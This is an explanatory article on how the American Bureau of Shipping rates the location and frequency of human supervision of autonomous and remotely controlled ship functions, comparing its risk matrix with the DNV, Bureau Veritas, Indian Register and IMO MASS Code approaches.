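# Human supervision of remote and autonomous ships: how its location and frequency count as risk factors

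## Who watches an autonomous ship, from where and how often

On an autonomous ship, machines do some of the work that a crew would otherwise do, such as keeping a lookout, choosing a course or running the engines. Regulators call it a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) and define it broadly, as a ship that can to some degree operate without human interaction. People still supervise these ships, either from the bridge or from a remote operations centre (ROC), a site away from the ship where people supervise or control it. Supervisors may watch continuously, check at intervals, or attend only when the system alerts them.

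The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a private body that sets technical rules for ships, treats where the human supervisor is and how often they check as risk factors. In its *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024), ABS assigns each of these functions a Low, Medium or High risk category based on the supervision arrangement and what a failure could lead to. Broadly, functions are in a higher category if their supervisor is remote or checks less often. This ordering rests on a testable assumption about how well people supervise.

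### Who sets the rules for ships

Governments agree on international ship safety treaties through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency with 176 member states. The best known of these treaties is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). According to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a country has to put the treaties into national law before they apply to ships flying its flag. In 2026 the IMO also adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships, which is voluntary for countries.

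The flag state is the country that registers the ship. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges it to exercise effective control over its ships and take the measures needed for safety at sea. Many flag states lack the technical staff or worldwide reach to inspect every ship themselves, so they delegate much of the work to classification societies. They also have to consider exemptions for autonomous ships, because existing regulations assume that responsible people are on board. ABS therefore tells shipowners to consult the flag state early, along with the states whose ports and waters the ship will use.

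A classification society, or "class", is a private body that sets technical rules for ships and certifies that ships meet them. *Classification societies* (2022), an information paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), traces the practice to insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London, who formed a committee in 1760 to have ships assessed independently. Their early register listed each hull's soundness as A, E, I, O or U and its equipment as good, middling or bad. Societies have since largely given up grades, and a ship is now either in class or out of it. IACS members, including ABS, class more than 90 per cent of the commercial tonnage in international trade.

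The society's surveyors review the plans, attend the construction and then inspect the ship every year, with a much fuller survey every fifth year. The certificate confirms only that the ship complies with the society's rules. IACS says it is not a warranty of safety, because the society has no control over how the owner mans, operates and maintains the ship between surveys.

A class notation is a code on that certificate recording which special rules the ship meets. Many notations are voluntary, and owners choose them to show a higher standard. But ABS requires its notations for autonomous and remote control functions on any ship it classes that has such a function permanently installed. These notations include a code for the supervision arrangement.

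Classification generally does not cover the number or qualifications of the crew, and ABS leaves the minimum training of remote operators to the flag state. An ABS notation therefore specifies where the supervisor is and how much attention the function must get, but not the supervisor's competence.

### What the machine does, who is aboard and who supervises

How much the machine does, whether anyone is on board, and how a person supervises can vary separately, but discussions of autonomous ships often conflate them.

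ABS's *Advisory on Autonomous Functionality* describes what the machine does by dividing a task into a loop of four steps, derived from a model of human information processing by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Monitoring means observing and measuring, analysis means making sense of the measurements, decision means choosing among the possible responses, and action means carrying out the choice. On a conventional bridge, the officer on watch does all four with the help of instruments. For example, the officer sees a ferry on the radar, works out that it will pass too close, decides to turn to starboard and gives the order.

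An imaginary coastal cargo ship carries containers overnight between two ports and has an autonomous navigation function. The function detects the ferry by radar and camera, calculates how close it will pass, selects the turn and steers the ship through it. An ordinary autopilot only follows predetermined orders, and ABS counts it as automation, whereas an autonomous function can choose a suitable response in circumstances that nobody planned for. The ABS scale includes two intermediate arrangements between the conventional bridge and the fully autonomous function.

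| ABS level | Monitoring | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
| Semi-autonomous | Machine | Machine | Machine or person | Machine or person |
| Autonomous | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

When the machine performs all four steps, the supervisor watches from outside the loop and can intervene. If the supervisor thinks the cargo ship is beginning its turn too late, he or she can override the function and steer, taking over both the decision and the action. ABS requires that the supervisor be able to do this at all times.

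Remote control differs from supervision because an operator ashore who steers the cargo ship by hand is in the loop and makes the decisions, even if the screens are the same ones a remote supervisor would use. ABS has a separate notation for remote control.

ABS calls it a misconception to equate an autonomous ship with an unmanned one. The cargo ship could navigate itself with engineers and deckhands on board, because the number of people a ship needs depends partly on maintenance, emergencies and regulations. Conversely, a ship with nobody aboard could have no autonomous navigation, if someone ashore steers it throughout. A ship whose navigation supervisor is ashore may still carry people who can fight a fire or restart a pump, though perhaps none whose job is to watch the sea.

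### Six ways to supervise one ship

ABS describes supervision by where the operator is and how often the operator watches. The operator is either on board or somewhere else, such as an office ashore or another vessel. Under continuous supervision, the operator watches without interruption while the function runs. Under periodic supervision, the operator checks at set intervals. Under on-demand supervision, which ABS calls "as needed", the operator attends only when the system alerts them or when a certain mode of operation requires it.

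ABS combines two operator locations with three degrees of attention to define six operations supervision levels. OP stands for an operator on board and RO for a remote operator. On the coastal cargo ship, the six levels might look like this.

| Level | Location and attention | On the coastal cargo ship |
|---|---|---|
| OP1 | On board, continuous | An officer on the bridge follows the traffic and the function's choices all night |
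| OP2 | On board, periodic | The officer does other work on the bridge and checks the traffic every fifteen minutes |
| OP3 | On board, on-demand | The officer does other work until an alarm sounds or the ship nears the harbour |
| RO1 | Remote, continuous | An operator ashore watches this ship's cameras, radar and chart without interruption |
| RO2 | Remote, periodic | The operator ashore brings up this ship's displays every fifteen minutes and otherwise does other work |
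| RO3 | Remote, on-demand | The operator ashore turns to this ship only when it calls or nears the harbour |

The fifteen minutes are only an example, and ABS prescribes no interval. The company running the ship chooses one, decides how to make sure that the check takes place, and records both in the concept of operations, which describes how the function will be used, by whom and within what limits. Two ships with the same RO2 on their certificates could therefore be checked at very different intervals, one every five minutes and the other every hour. The company also defines the events that trigger a call to an on-demand supervisor.

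Even under periodic or on-demand supervision, ABS calls for the operator station to be constantly manned during designated periods of operation. The number in the code describes how much attention the function must receive, which is less than the time someone spends at the station.

A function can have supervisors both on board and elsewhere. In ABS's example, AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2), one operator on the ship and another elsewhere each check a navigation function periodically.

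### What a supervisor needs in order to help

A supervisor who must step in when a function fails needs what is usually called situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The IMO's code for autonomous ships, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), defines it in the same three parts. On the cargo ship, the supervisor sees the ferry's lights, understands that it is crossing from starboard and that the cargo ship must give way, and expects the two to meet in ten minutes. Someone who has only just turned to the screen may see the lights but not yet understand the situation or anticipate what comes next.

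A silent failure is a fault that raises no alarm. For example, the cargo ship's satellite position could drift two hundred metres to one side while every chart display still shows the ship in the middle of the channel. Without an alarm, an on-demand supervisor would have no reason to look. To detect the fault, someone would have to notice a mismatch, such as a buoy that appears on the wrong side of the bow.

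Time matters as much as knowledge. Available time is how long the situation allows before it is too late to act. Response time is how long a person needs to take effective action, counting from the first sign of trouble in front of them and including the time to understand it. At 12 knots the cargo ship covers a nautical mile in five minutes. If an anchored barge lies two miles ahead, and the ship must begin its turn at least half a mile short of it, the available time is seven and a half minutes. A supervisor who needs three minutes will manage comfortably if an alarm sounds at the start. If there is no alarm and the supervisor first looks after six minutes, the same three-minute response comes too late. The condition for a successful rescue is therefore:

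delay before the person looks + response time < available time

The supervisor's location could affect how long a response takes, and the frequency of checks could affect how soon it starts. IMO asks that crew and remote operators have "ample time" to establish situation awareness and take control, but doesn't specify how much time that is.

A ship can also give its supervisor more time by entering a fallback state, the safest condition it can reach when it cannot continue normally. The cargo ship might stop and hold position clear of the channel until somebody has worked out what is wrong. This helps only if a machine or a person detects that the ship has to stop. A position error that no system has detected will not trigger the fallback or the alarm.

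### Two claims, and what would support them

The assumption behind the ABS ordering is really a pair of claims, and either could be true without the other.

One claim is that a remote supervisor is riskier than one on board, given the same ship, function and degree of attention. For the cargo ship, the fair comparisons are OP1 with RO1, OP2 with RO2 and OP3 with RO3. The other claim is that periodic or on-demand supervision is riskier than continuous supervision from the same place. The comparisons for this are OP1 with OP2 or OP3, and RO1 with RO2 or RO3. Comparing OP1 with RO3 changes both location and frequency, so any difference could come from either.

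ABS defines risk as the frequency of an event multiplied by its consequence. A supervision arrangement could raise risk by letting more failures turn into accidents or by making the accidents worse.

The most direct evidence would be accident rates from ships that differ only in how they are supervised. Such data are scarce because there are still few remotely supervised ships and serious accidents are rare. ABS also lists OP3 and RO3 as the typical levels for fully autonomous functions, and continuous and periodic remote supervision only for semi-autonomous ones. Ships with less frequent supervision will therefore tend to have more capable machines, so a simple comparison of accident rates would mix the effects of supervision and machine capability.

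Most of the usable evidence is likely to be indirect. A good test of location would put comparable officers in the same traffic situation, some on a simulated bridge and some at a remote station, and measure what they notice, how soon they act and whether the action works. Records of lost or delayed communications, and of faults that only someone on board can fix, would also be relevant. If remote supervisors did as well as those on the bridge, and the communications link was reliable, the case for treating location as a risk factor would be much weaker.

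The useful experiments on frequency vary how often people look and include silent failures for them to find. The claim that frequency is a risk factor gains support if continuous watchers catch more of these failures, or catch them in time to act, but is weakened if people who watch for hours stop noticing and miss much the same faults as those who check now and then. Accidents that happened while an officer was on watch throughout are also relevant, although a comparison is needed to show that another arrangement would have done better.

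ABS uses the risk category to decide how strictly it checks a function, and takes into account the operator's ability to regain control when the function fails. For functions above the Low category, it requires stricter software controls, a second power feed for control and alarm systems, and onboard networks that keep critical tasks running after a single failure. A High category can mean that a person is less able to recover from a failure, so the equipment has to fail less often. It is not a criticism of the ship, unlike the poor grades that the Lloyd's insurers gave worn hulls.

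The chance of an accident is roughly the chance that the function fails dangerously, multiplied by the chance that the supervisor does not recover the ship in time. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor on the cargo ship's bridge fails to recover it in one dangerous failure out of ten, and a supervisor ashore in two out of ten. With the same equipment, moving the supervisor ashore doubles the accident rate. If the stricter equipment requirements halve the number of dangerous failures, the accident rate returns to its original level. A good safety record among remotely supervised ships with the stronger equipment would then be weak evidence against the claim that supervising from shore adds risk, because the equipment may have made up for the distance.

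## How the American Bureau of Shipping turns supervision into a risk category

ABS applies risk categories to individual functions rather than whole ships. The coastal cargo ship might have an autonomous navigation function, a remotely controlled ballast system and conventional engines, and the navigation and ballast functions would each have their own category. The company that runs the ship takes the lead in assigning the categories, and ABS verifies them. They do this before the detailed engineering because each category determines which design and test requirements apply.

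To assign the category, the company finds the function's supervision level and consequence category in a matrix and reads off Low, Medium or High.

### What a failure could lead to

ABS has three consequence categories.

| Consequence category | What a failure could lead to | Typical functions |
|---|---|---|
| I | No danger to people, the ship or the environment | Non-essential services |
| II | Danger eventually | Keeping the ship in its normal operating and habitable condition |
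| III | Danger immediately | Propulsion, steering and ship safety |

The cargo ship's navigation function belongs in Category III because a missed turn can put the ship in front of a ferry within minutes. ABS lists navigation and collision avoidance as examples of Category III functions. Managing the fresh-water supply would probably be in Category II, since the crew can use the water already in the tanks for a while.

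The categories reflect whether a function's failure leads to danger and how soon, but not how severe the accident could be. Steering is in Category III both on a ship carrying gravel and on one carrying liquefied gas, although an accident on the gas carrier could be far worse.

ABS records the consequence category on the class certificate as a comment beside the notation. The risk category is not part of the notation, but anyone who knows the supervision level and the consequence category can look it up.

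### The matrix

The rows of the matrix show who supervises on board and the columns show who supervises remotely, since a function can have both. ABS prints one half of the matrix for autonomous functions and the other for remote control functions. The two halves differ in one cell. The last column applies only to autonomous functions, because a remote control function always has a remote operator.

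| Operator on board | Consequence category | RO1 | RO2 | RO3 | No remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OP1 | I | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OP1 | II | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OP1 | III | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OP2 | I | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OP2 | II | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| OP2 | III | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| OP3 | I | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OP3 | II | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
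| OP3 | III | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| None | I | Medium (Low for remote control functions) | Medium | Medium | – |
| None | II | Medium | High | High | – |
| None | III | High | High | High | – |

The dashes stand for a function with no operator anywhere, which ABS does not allow.

"None" in the first column means that the function has no operator on board. An engineer in the engine room does not change the rating of the navigation function unless he or she is also its designated operator. "Remote" includes both an operator on an escort boat two hundred metres away and an operator on another continent, and the matrix has the same columns for both.

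### One navigation function at every supervision level

On the cargo ship, the navigation function is Low risk if an officer follows the traffic all night (OP1), even though a navigation failure could be immediately dangerous. The function is Medium if the officer checks every fifteen minutes (OP2) or waits for an alarm (OP3). It stays Medium if the company adds an operator ashore who watches the same traffic continuously. If the company then hands navigation entirely to the operator ashore, the function becomes High, whether that operator watches continuously, checks at intervals or waits for a call.

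The fresh-water function, in Category II, follows the same pattern when its operator is on board. If the only operator is remote, the function is rated Medium under continuous supervision and High otherwise, so here the company can avoid a High rating by having someone ashore watch it all the time.

In August 2025, ABS (2025) announced the classification of the Saildrone Surveyor, a 20-metre unmanned vessel. Its notation is AUTONOMOUS (NAV, MNV, PRP, AUX, RO3), according to Ocean News' *ABS Issues Full Class for Saildrone Surveyor Deep-Water USV*. The first four codes stand for navigation, manoeuvring, propulsion and auxiliary functions, and RO3 stands for remote, on-demand supervision. If the navigation function is in Category III, as in ABS's own examples, its risk level in the matrix is High, the top rating.

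### How much location and frequency count

Changing only the location or only the frequency of supervision shows how each one counts in the matrix. For an autonomous function with a single operator, the changes are as follows.

| Change | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location: OP1 to RO1 | Low to Medium | Low to Medium | Low to High |
| Location: OP2 to RO2, or OP3 to RO3 | Low to Medium | Medium to High | Medium to High |
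| Frequency on board: OP1 to OP2 or OP3 | Stays Low | Low to Medium | Low to Medium |
| Frequency ashore: RO1 to RO2 or RO3 | Stays Medium | Medium to High | Stays High |
| OP2 to OP3, or RO2 to RO3 | No change | No change | No change |

Moving the operator off the ship raises the risk rating in every case. The largest increase, from Low to High, is for a Category III function under continuous supervision. Supervising less often has a smaller and less consistent effect. Categories II and III rise one step when the operator is on board, but only Category II rises when the operator is ashore.

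That patchiness is partly due to the scale having only three ratings. A Category III function with a remote operator is already rated High under continuous supervision, and High is the top rating. The equal ratings for RO1 and RO3 therefore don't necessarily mean that ABS considers them equally safe.

The scale has room to rate periodic and on-demand supervision differently when the supervisor is on board, so it does not explain why the two always get the same rating. Only an officer who checks periodically has a regular chance to notice a silent failure, yet the cargo ship's navigation function is rated Medium under either arrangement.

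A company also gets no credit in the matrix for adding a remote operator when there is already an operator on board. Suppose the cargo ship's officer is on call while someone ashore watches continuously. The person ashore might spot a silent failure and telephone the bridge, but the rating is the same as for the officer alone. This is cautious because the remote operator's help depends on a link that can fail.

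Being on board can count for more than continuous attention. For a Category III function, an officer on board who attends only on demand gives a Medium risk rating, while an operator ashore who watches continuously gives a High one. The rule that operator stations be constantly manned during designated periods makes this more reasonable, since the on-demand officer should be close to the controls. Even so, the ordering depends on the assumption that being on board matters more than having followed the situation.

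The American Bureau of Shipping is most lenient when supervision is continuous and on board. It then rates every function Low risk, even one whose failure is immediately dangerous, which assumes that the officer stays attentive through hours in which nothing happens.

The difference between eventual and immediate danger has almost no effect on the rating. Categories II and III are rated differently only when the sole operator is remote and watches continuously. With an on-demand officer on board, both are Medium. One would expect the difference to matter more with the on-demand officer, because a late start does more harm when there is little time to act.

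ABS rates an autonomous Category I function as Medium risk whenever it has no operator on board, even though its failure leads to no danger. Since ABS defines risk as frequency multiplied by consequence, Low would seem the natural rating. ABS does rate the equivalent remote control function as Low under continuous supervision, and gives no reason for the difference.

### What each risk category requires

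The ordinary ABS rules for the ship and its machinery apply in every risk category, including Low, and the requirements for autonomous functions also apply. ABS adds to these requirements as the risk category rises.

| Subject | Low | Added at Medium | Added at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and hardware | ABS rules for Category II computer systems | Stricter rules for Category III computer systems | Nothing |
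| Software tests | Simulation or physical tests | Both | Nothing |
| Data networks | Checks on data integrity, recovery of bad data, acceptable delay | Critical tasks continue after a single failure or during a poor connection; network monitoring; protection of data and commands between ship and shore | Nothing |
| Power for control, monitoring and alarms | Ordinary ship rules | Two separate feeds, automatic changeover, alarm on loss of power | Display of the status of both feeds; for manoeuvring functions, one feed from the emergency switchboard |
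| Voice link to a remote station, where the function needs one | No set number of channels | Two channels | Nothing |
| Data-driven models | Documents on the data, training and evaluation | Version records, performance monitoring and alarms | Risk assessment, simulations and trials, defined operating limits with alerts |

The Category II and III computer systems in the first row are classes in ABS's general rules for ships, separate from the consequence categories with the same numerals. For example, the cargo ship's navigation function is in consequence category III throughout, but under OP1 its risk category is low, so only the Category II computer rules apply.

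Most of the added requirements come between Low and Medium. If the cargo ship's officer checks every fifteen minutes instead of watching all night, a second power feed is required, either from a different section of the ship's electrical system or from a battery supply. The software for the critical systems must pass simulated and physical tests. The test plan must cover every operational situation the function may meet, including degraded sensors.

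The main addition from Medium to High is scrutiny of data-driven models, such as one that has learned from many labelled pictures to recognise other vessels in camera images. The company must assess what could go wrong with the model, including too little training data. It must also run simulations that are as comprehensive as possible, followed by trials that include damage to sensors.

ABS accepts that nobody can test such a model in every condition at sea, so it asks for a "model operation envelope", the range of conditions and inputs within which the model's decisions should be reasonable. If the envelope for the cargo ship's camera model excludes dense fog, the system must raise an alert when dense fog develops and then take a suitable step, such as handing control to the operator or entering a fail-safe mode. This requirement is sensible when nobody on board is watching the sea. It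 would also help an officer who looks up only every fifteen minutes, but at Medium ABS requires only that the company monitor the model's performance and provide alarms for it.

Location therefore affects the risk label more than frequency does, but the equipment requirements are balanced differently. For an existing ship, the most expensive change may well be giving up a continuous watch on board, because that is when duplicate power, tougher networks and stricter software rules start to apply. A ship that already meets these requirements under OP2 and then moves its supervisor ashore needs little more for its new risk category, apart from the work on its models.

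Location affects the requirements through the matrix, but moving supervision ashore also brings in requirements for remote operator stations that apply whatever the risk category. A station on land needs an uninterruptible power supply, and every station needs protection against cyber attack, a live video feed and an effective backup in case the video fails. ABS can waive the video where seeing the operation would not increase safety. Surveyors attend at both the ship and the station when the company tests the connection, and the tests include what the function does when the link is lost, intermittent or poor. ABS also surveys the station every year.

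### When the operator controls the ship from ashore

Remote control functions have their own section in the requirements, although much of it refers back to the rules for autonomous functions. An operator on board is optional and acts as a backup who can regain control. For these functions, the OP1 row describes a ship that someone ashore steers while a backup on the bridge supervises continuously.

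Because the ship relies on commands from elsewhere, ABS adds safeguards. A loss of power on the ship must trigger an alarm at the remote control station. If a station on land loses power, its backup supply must last long enough to transfer control to someone on board or to put the ship in a safe state. The company must also show that the ship can reach a safe state after a failure, through redundant systems or some other means.

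The requirements for data-driven models apply here too, but a ship that someone steers by hand may have no such models. A remotely steered ship with nobody on the bridge could therefore be High and have nearly the same equipment as a Medium one. The main differences are that the remote control station must display the status of the power feeds and that a manoeuvring function needs one of its feeds from the emergency switchboard.

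It is also unclear what infrequent supervision means for remote control. ABS's *Autonomy*, a page introducing the requirements, defines a remote control function as one that a person controls in real time. Under the requirements, the remote operator must be able to monitor the operation at all times. Yet they include RO2 and RO3, and give REMOTE-CON (NAV, RO2) as an example of a navigation function under periodic supervision. They also describe one arrangement as under "continuous periodic supervision". Perhaps the operator sets a course and an autopilot holds it until the next check, but ABS does not explain how real-time control fits with periodic supervision.

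### The reasons ABS gives

The considerations behind ABS's risk categories include the operator's ability to regain control, the consequences of a failure, and the effect of faults in connected systems. ABS does not explain how each of the six supervision levels affects the operator's ability to regain control. Location presumably matters because an officer on the bridge, unlike an operator ashore, can take the controls when the satellite link is down. Frequency presumably matters because someone who has been watching should know sooner that they need to regain control.

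In its passage on reliability, ABS also argues that ships with autonomous and remote control functions need more reliable equipment. Conventional ships depend on constant human involvement, and these functions are likely to reduce the time people spend monitoring equipment on site. Crews notice faults as well as steer the ship. An engineer who walks past a pump may hear a worn bearing long before it causes an alarm, but nobody ashore will hear it without a sensor.

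ABS cites no experiment, accident statistics or survey to support the ordering. Its reference list is mostly ship rules, international conventions, legal scholarship and systems engineering. Three entries deal more directly with people and machines: the 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens on which ABS's four-step loop is based, a 1978 work by Sheridan and Verplank on the control of undersea machines, and a 2007 mining conference paper by Farrelly and Records on what remote operations centres can learn from other industries. ABS does not connect any of them to the matrix.

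When it published the first version of the rules, ABS (2021) said that remote-control and autonomous tug projects in Europe, Asia and the Americas had informed them. Such projects can reveal problems with communication links, displays and handovers, but measuring the effect of supervision would require operating the tugs under several supervision arrangements in comparable conditions.

The matrix is best understood as engineering judgement about who will be able to help. That judgement may well be right, but evidence for it has to come from outside the matrix.

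### How the rules have changed since 2021

ABS published the first version in July 2021 as a guide, a type of ABS document that contains requirements only for optional notations. *Autonomous and Remote-Control Functions* (2021), ABS's short summary of that guide, lists a supervision level in the AUTONOMOUS notation but only a function category in REMOTE-CON. The certificate for a remotely controlled ship therefore did not yet have to show how closely the ship was supervised.

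In July 2022 ABS turned the guide into mandatory requirements. The August 2022 edition made the risk category depend on the supervision level and the consequence category, and also included a supervision level in the REMOTE-CON notation. The matrix first appeared in that edition, and ABS kept every cell unchanged in the October 2024 edition.

The requirements attached to each category did change. In 2022, a Medium function had to meet the requirements of one cyber security notation and a High function those of another. The October 2024 edition replaced these with newer cyber rules based on common IACS requirements. ABS takes the vessel's size and risk level into account when applying the new rules, but the rules no longer have separate steps for Medium and High functions. This removed one of the clearer differences between the two categories, which is partly why they now differ mainly on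 data-driven models.

The same edition relaxed two points about supervision. In 2022 ABS required the operator station for an autonomous function to be constantly manned. It now adds "during designated periods of operation", which would allow the station to be empty for part of a voyage. ABS also added on-demand supervision on board to the typical levels for semi-autonomous functions.

The October 2024 edition still appears to have been current in mid-2026. A June list of notations (ABS, 2026) shows no change to the AUTONOMOUS notation after January 2025, when ABS added a function category for software that coordinates several functions during a voyage.

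The October 2024 edition left fully autonomous and unmanned vessels to case-by-case consideration. In December 2026, ABS published separate requirements for vessels under 500 gross tons (a measure of internal volume) that normally operate with no crew or passengers, according to *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Schuler, 2026). The requirements cover autonomous functions, remote control functions and safe fallback arrangements. Owners of vessels shorter than 24 metres can choose independent certification instead of classification.

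### What the matrix leaves to other documents

The matrix does not account for the number of ships each operator supervises. An operator on call falls under RO3 whether they cover one ship or twenty, although two of the twenty might call at the same time. ABS requires the concept of operations to give the number of people at the remote location, their roles and how the company organises them. ABS sets no limit on ships per operator, but the concept of operations could include one.

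The risk category also doesn't include the available time, beyond the rough distinction between eventual and immediate danger. The concept of operations must state the conditions under which the operator should intervene and retake control. The rules on backup power address time more concretely. The battery supply must last until the function has ended safely and the operator has control, and the company must submit calculations to justify the battery's size. Those calculations need some estimate of how long a handover takes, but ABS does not specify one.

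ABS covers interface quality in its rules on operator stations, where it asks for a "sufficient level of situational awareness" that depends on the operation. Tests have to show that the displays, alarms and manual takeover work, but the listed tests do not time how long an operator takes to notice a fault, understand it and act. A station that shows a developing collision at a glance and one that spreads the same information over six screens could therefore both pass, and the function's risk category would be the same with either.

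The company must also carry out a risk assessment, separate from looking up the risk category. The assessment must cover the operator's role, the interface, the ship's surroundings and the failure of a remote station, and show that foreseeable hazards and failures will not leave the ship in an uncontrollable situation. The company proposes the method and the criteria for acceptable risk, and ABS reviews them. A weakness found in the assessment can lead to extra safeguards, but it does not change the risk category because the matrix has no input for it.

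MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a study by ABS, the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the navigation company Avikus. They want to leave the bridge of a very large ore carrier empty only under defined low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passages, and ABS will apply a structured safety evaluation. If a crew member remained on call, the navigation function would most naturally be OP3 and therefore Medium, whether the conditions allowed an empty bridge for an hour in mid-ocean or for most of a voyage through busier water.

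Supervision can also change after the ship enters service. ABS requires a company to assess certain changes before making them, including changes to staffing levels, operator qualifications and the concept of operations, and it reviews material changes to the concept of operations. A company that wanted to give each remote operator ten ships instead of two would have to go through this process. But each function's risk category would stay the same if its supervision level and consequence category did not change.

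## How other classification societies and the international code treat supervision

Like ABS, other classification societies and the safety code that the IMO adopted in May 2026 describe autonomous ships partly by who controls them and from where. ABS uses a matrix to assign a risk category, whereas the other schemes mostly rely on an assessment of the individual ship to determine the level of risk.

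### DNV's modes and locations

On 1 January 2025, the Norwegian classification society DNV introduced four Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS) notations, one each for navigation, engineering, safety and operational functions. DNV's *AROS Class Notations* explains that each notation includes a mode of operation and a location of control. The location can be onboard, off-ship or hybrid, where both the crew and remote operators can run the function.

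DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* describes the four modes.

| Mode | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Carries out commands | Operates the function from somewhere other than the ship |
| Decision support | Analyses the situation and gives advice | Decides whether to follow the advice |
| Supervised autonomy | Decides and acts without waiting for approval | Learns the system's intentions in real time and can stop or override it |
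| Full autonomy | Decides and acts | Steps in only in exceptional circumstances |

One function can have several modes. In DNV's example, AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC), a ship navigates with decision support in some parts of the voyage and supervised autonomy in others, under hybrid control. On the coastal cargo ship, the officer might choose the turns near the harbour and let the function choose them in open water, and an operator ashore could also take over.

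The mode mainly shows who makes the decisions, but it also limits how rarely the person can attend. Decision support needs someone close at hand whenever a decision comes up, because advice is useless if nobody is there to act on it. The limit is less definite for supervised autonomy, where DNV expects the operator to know the system's intentions in real time but gives no interval for checking them. Supervised autonomy could plausibly cover both an officer who follows the traffic all night and one who looks every fifteen minutes, whereas ABS rates the navigation function Low in the first case and Medium in the second.

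Mode and location also overlap. DNV defines remote control as operation by someone who is elsewhere, so for a remotely controlled function, specifying the location only adds whether the crew can operate it too.

### How DNV deals with the risk

DNV does not attach a risk rating to any mode or location in its descriptions of AROS. A company seeking a notation goes through a risk-based process and must meet functional requirements, which vary with the system and the notation. For example, the ship must be able to respond to abnormal events. The aim is for the ship to be at least as safe as a conventional one, regardless of where its operator is located.

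The process comes from DNV-CG-0264, a guideline that DNV first published in 2018. Vogler, Sames and colleagues at DNV describe its two parts. System qualification verifies a critical component, such as collision-avoidance software, and other ships can then reuse it. Concept qualification examines the design of the whole vessel and its concept of operations. If the cargo ship's owner moved the supervisor ashore, the software might need little new work, but the concept would change.

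When a ship is controlled from elsewhere, the assessment also covers the remote centre and the communications link. DNV has also distinguished between remote operators who have help on board and those who don't. *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (DNV, 2021), an earlier edition of the guideline, describes one arrangement that assumes the crew can carry out certain tasks for the remote personnel. Another, the remote engineering watch, assumes the remote personnel get no such help with the machinery. On the cargo ship, the arrangement could determine whether an operator who sees a pump fail can ask somebody to restart it. The ABS matrix does not make this distinction.

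An individual assessment can account for such details, but Vogler and colleagues report that case-by-case qualification in earlier projects led to inconsistent interpretations of what was safe and a good deal of extra engineering work. They designed AROS partly to reduce these problems, but still see a need for more quantitative performance measures and clearer competency standards for remote operators. Until those exist, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the same operator ashore is good enough. Using ABS's matrix, they would reach the same answer, although it might be the wrong one for that ship.

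DNV engineer Are Jørgensen says that humans often cause incidents but can also stop small ones from becoming catastrophes. He also says that removing the crew's accommodation could shrink an 80-metre vessel to 20 metres and reduce risk. An empty ship has no one on board who could be hurt, even if its supervisor is less able to rescue the ship. The ABS matrix reflects the weaker rescue but not the absence of people on board, so the empty ship's navigation function stays in Category III.

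### Bureau Veritas and the Indian Register of Shipping

Bureau Veritas, a French classification society, treats the shift of control from ship to shore as gradual. Its *NI641 Guidelines for autonomous shipping* (2019) is a guidance note with recommendations for systems that can make decisions and act with or without human supervision. The society describes autonomy by a degree of automation (how much decision-making authority people give the system) and a degree of control. Its *Different Degrees of Control* (2024) lists four degrees of direct and remote control, which describe how control passes from the workstations on board to the remote centre. This summary does not specify what each degree requires of the supervisor, so it is unclear from it whether the scale also reflects how often someone watches.

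IIMS, a professional body for marine surveyors, summarises a Bureau Veritas white paper in *Autonomous shipping whitepaper explores degrees of automation*. According to the white paper, human error matters most at low degrees of automation and system error at high ones. The supervisor of a highly automated ship therefore has to notice a machine's mistakes. IIMS also reports that the main benefit of autonomous ships is greater safety through less human error, but a shift from human to system errors does not show that the total has fallen.

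The Indian Register of Shipping's *Guidelines on Remotely Operated Vessels and Autonomous Surface Vessels* (2021) sets out five levels, AUTN 1 to AUTN 5, based on when the operator can intervene, which is close to a measure of frequency. At the first two levels, the operator makes the decisions. At AUTN 3, the system can choose an action but needs the operator's permission to begin it. At AUTN 4, the system starts the process itself, then waits a set time before executing the action so that the operator can stop it. At AUTN 5, the system acts without waiting, and the operator can intervene in an emergency.

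The wait at AUTN 4 helps only if a supervisor checks the system during it. Suppose the cargo ship must begin its turn for the anchored barge within seven and a half minutes, and the function selects a turn immediately, then waits two minutes before starting it. An officer who is watching has two minutes to object, and the ship can still turn in time. An officer who looks briefly every fifteen minutes, with no alert, has about a 13 per cent chance (2 ÷ 15) of looking during the wait. If the function has not detected the barge, it will not propose a turn for the officer to object to.

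The Indian Register treats remote control as a capability that a vessel needs for AUTN 2 and every higher level. The suffix R marks a system that people can control remotely. The master, who commands the ship, may be anywhere as long as command, control and communication remain adequate.

The Indian Register of Shipping requires a risk assessment that covers systems on board and ashore and aims to make the risks as low as reasonably practicable. The owner must also document how the vessel will behave if the expected human input does not come in normal operation, in an emergency or after a communications failure. The Register doesn't derive a risk category from the location or frequency of supervision. If an on-call supervisor may answer late, the owner's documentation could be more informative than such a category.

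### What the international code asks of supervisors

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code for cargo ships. It sets goals and leaves most of the technical solutions to the companies that build and run the ships. Its general goal is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. A flag state can authorise class societies to issue the certificates.

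The concept of operations should state who supervises each function in each mode, how, and from where. The supervisor can be software, because IMO's definition of an "agent" covers people and computer systems that perform or supervise control actions. The crew and remote operators responsible for the ship should still be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it and check its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it when necessary.

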